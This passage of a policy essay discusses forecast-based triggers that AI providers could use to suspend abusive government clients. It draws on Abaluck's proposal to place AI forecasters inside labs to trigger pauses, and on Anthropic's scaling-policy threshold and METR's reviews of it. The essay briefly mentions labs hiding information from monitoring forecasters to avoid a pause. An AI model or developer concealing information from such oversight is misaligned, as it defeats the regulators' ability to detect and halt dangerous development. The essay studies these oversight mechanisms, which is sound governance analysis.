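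That comparison was between cash and no cash, so it doesn't show that speed matters. *Early Aid, Livelihood Protection, or Both?* (Humphrey and Kurtz, 2026) reports that most early evaluations had this limitation, and that newer ones compare aid given before a shock with aid given after it. *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in Bangladesh and Nepal, compared cash paid within days of a flood with the same amount paid months later. The faster payment improved food security and well-being. The method has spread. In 2024, WFP had plans covering 43 countries and acted on forecasts 13 times.

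Triggers are much easier to write for floods than for ministries. Gauges measure a river every day, whereas a ministry can hide what it does, and rivers flood often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. A false flood alarm also does little damage, since it gives a poor family two weeks' food money it could use anyway, while a false suspension takes a service away from a customer.

The readiness trigger is the part worth copying. When a coup happens or a country's forecast risk doubles, a provider could automatically release a budget for reviewers and translators and have them work out which accounts belong to the security forces. If no abuse follows, the provider has lost some staff time. It would still need evidence about a particular customer before restricting that customer.

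### Forecasts as a regulator's tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (2026), the economist Jason Abaluck proposes using forecasts to trigger something closer to a suspension. A government agency or its contractor would run several AI models as forecasters inside every leading AI laboratory. With read-only access to code, training runs and research notes, the models would estimate the probability of specific disasters up to a year ahead if the laboratory continues as planned. If that probability exceeded a set threshold, the laboratory would have to pause. It could resume once the estimated probability of disaster after resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

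The proposal is strongest on definitions. Each forecast must fix five things, as a betting contract would. In Abaluck's example, OpenAI releases a future model by a certain date without enhanced biological safeguards, and the forecasters estimate the chance that an AI-assisted incident kills at least a million people, anywhere in the world, within a year of that date, with the model as a substantial cause. The same template works for client abuse:

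| What the forecast fixes | For the security ministry |
|---|---|
| Condition | The provider leaves the ministry's access unchanged until 31 December |
| Outcome | Police detain at least 100 people for journalism or peaceful protest |
| Deadline | 30 June of the following year |
| Place | Anywhere in the country |
| Role of the AI | The service helped identify the people detained |

Such disasters are too rare to test a forecaster on, so Abaluck would check the models on frequent events, such as release dates and minor security incidents, and compare their forecasts with those of good human forecasters before relying on them. A provider could do the same with smaller events, such as whether a ministry will ask within three months for a safeguard to be removed.

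He doesn't set a threshold, except to say that a 10% chance of extinction within a year would require immediate action. He also acknowledges that a regulator ideally needs to know how much an intervention would change the risk. A provider could get a misleading estimate of this if it asked for one forecast if the ministry keeps access and another if it loses access, then subtracted. A forecaster who imagines the provider cutting off the ministry may assume that something terrible has come to light, so the second forecast could be higher than the first even if cutting off access lowers the risk.

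A provider should restore a suspended ministry's access only on positive evidence, such as an inspector's report. During the suspension, the provider receives no requests from the ministry, so the forecast risk may fall simply because there is no new information.

Abaluck recognises that laboratories might hide information from the forecasters to avoid a pause, and he would punish deliberate concealment with heavy fines, loss of permission to train models and criminal charges. A provider can't fine a ministry, but it can include a contract clause that makes obstructing a review grounds for suspension.

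### A threshold that Anthropic set for itself

The best public example of an AI company reaching its own threshold concerns research, not customers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the policy used to contain a binary trigger. If Anthropic's AI reached a certain level, the company would stop training it unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe.

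On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, though it found it hard to be confident of this. Two weeks later it rewrote its policy and dropped the pledge to stop. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets out the current threshold, which can be met in either of two ways. The first is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is met if the company comes to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 81.

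Outsiders doubted how Anthropic judged its position. In May METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic reported publicly in August that the speed-up was below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called a true figure above two plausible in the private version of the August report. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures.

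In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the line, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards no. On 6 November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from the published documents that Anthropic was already past its threshold. She works at METR but hadn't seen the private evidence.

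Four days later Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The declaration appeared in an amended prospectus, and *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which may have encouraged candour.

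Letting expectation count was sensible, because Anthropic had admitted in an earlier amendment that it failed to notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Client abuse has the same lag, since the arrests come after the uploads, and a provider could use the words "observe or expect" in its own trigger. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic hasn't published the forecasts behind its decision, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

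Anthropic has to do less after crossing the line than the old policy would have required. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for threats, to pursue ambitious security research, and to publish reports for outside review. It doesn't plan to stop training, and in November it was still "evaluating the implications".

So the threshold worked as an alarm, since Anthropic declared it met without waiting for conclusive data, but the promise to stop did not hold. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, defends the change, arguing that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises people had relied on for important decisions. Both are probably right, which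 is the problem with a rule that its author can rewrite just as it starts to bind. A provider could reduce this problem by announcing that any weakening of a trigger takes effect only after six months and never applies to a case already open.

Anthropic's reason for the change applies less to decisions about customers. It feared that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development and it would lose its ability to do safety research. A provider that refuses one security ministry loses a contract but doesn't fall behind in research.

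The argument over 1.97 and 2 also shows the weakness of relying on a single threshold. Anthropic suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences might be sensible. The invented ministry faced four thresholds, so a dispute over a few percentage points would have moved it by at most one step.

Sticking to a threshold isn't enough either if the threshold is wrong. By its own account, OpenAI followed its rule on when to call the police in 2025, but the rule set too high a bar.

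### Who should decide

Company leaders are in the best practical position to decide whether to cut off a client. They can see the account, have the contractual right to suspend it, and can act in an afternoon. But they would lose revenue by suspending it, and the harm from leaving it active falls on strangers. They will also usually be judging a customer their own colleagues worked hard to win.

An independent panel has less reason to protect the contract, but it knows only what the company shows it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined another part of the August report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication or redact any of its text. Anthropic redacted nothing, but a panel that deals with angry ministries shouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. It would need a written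 right to see the account's records and publish its decisions, and its members would need fixed terms and protection from being dismissed for a ruling the company dislikes. Even then, a panel that meets once a month can't keep to a 72-hour deadline, so it suits appeals and overrides better than first decisions.

A shared industry body could stop a client from moving to a competitor. In the earlier example, suspending a ministry that already had a second supplier spared 120 of 1,200 protest organisers in a year. If every major provider suspended the ministry at the same time, and it needed three months to install an open-weight model that found 20% fewer people, the suspensions would spare 480.

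The same reach makes mistakes worse, because a harmless customer would lose every provider at once. Competition law may also restrict agreements among rivals to refuse a customer. Companies could instead adopt the same trigger and apply it separately. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar for AI development, in which each laboratory adopts "common limits" and doesn't cross one until it can understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures on Anthropic's behalf but sees drawbacks in Pachocki's suggested measure, which tracks how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's policy also contains commitments that apply only if the company is confident that its competitors are doing the same. A provider could similarly promise to refuse any ministry that two others have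 suspended after their own investigations.

OpenAI makes a serious argument that accountable democratic institutions, rather than "a small group of private actors", should decide how governments use AI. Voters can remove a government, courts can overrule it, and its laws bind every provider in the country, including resellers. If a few executives decided which of the world's police forces could use the best AI, they would hold an alarming amount of power, even if they used it well. Anthropic also thinks third parties should ultimately judge whether AI developers' safety arguments are adequate.

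But the client is often a government. In the invented case, the emergency decree had authorised everything the ministry did. OpenAI makes accountability a condition of deferring to a government, so it wouldn't defer to that one, but an elected government can also abuse people. Allison-Hope and Levine report that US federal agents used AI and other technology to track protesters as well as undocumented migrants during an immigration crackdown in Minnesota. In response to the argument for deference, they say that a company remains responsible for what it sells. If harm is reasonably foreseeable, they argue, the company should act to prevent or reduce it, both in deciding whether to make the sale and in choosing how to train the model and which functions to offer.

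The two positions are closer than they sound, because OpenAI also refuses some uses whoever the partner is. It says it should not deploy powerful AI where "no appropriate actor can meaningfully oversee" how people use it. A provider could turn that principle into an indicator by starting a review when a government dismisses its inspectors. A legislature can allow its police to use AI for some purpose without requiring any particular company to supply it. If there are several suppliers, one company's refusal doesn't block the policy. But the case for leaving the decision to public institutions is stronger when only one company has a model good enough for the job, because its refusal is then closer to a veto.

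These roles can be combined. Reviewers can switch off functions, a named executive outside sales can suspend accounts, and a panel can hear appeals and read every override. The law can set minimum requirements, and the courts can make the final decision. When the client is the provider's own government, the panel should also confirm the first decision, because executives then have the most to lose, as Anthropic found with the Pentagon. The panel couldn't protect the company from retaliation, but its published reasons would make it harder for officials to dismiss the decision as one executive's politics.
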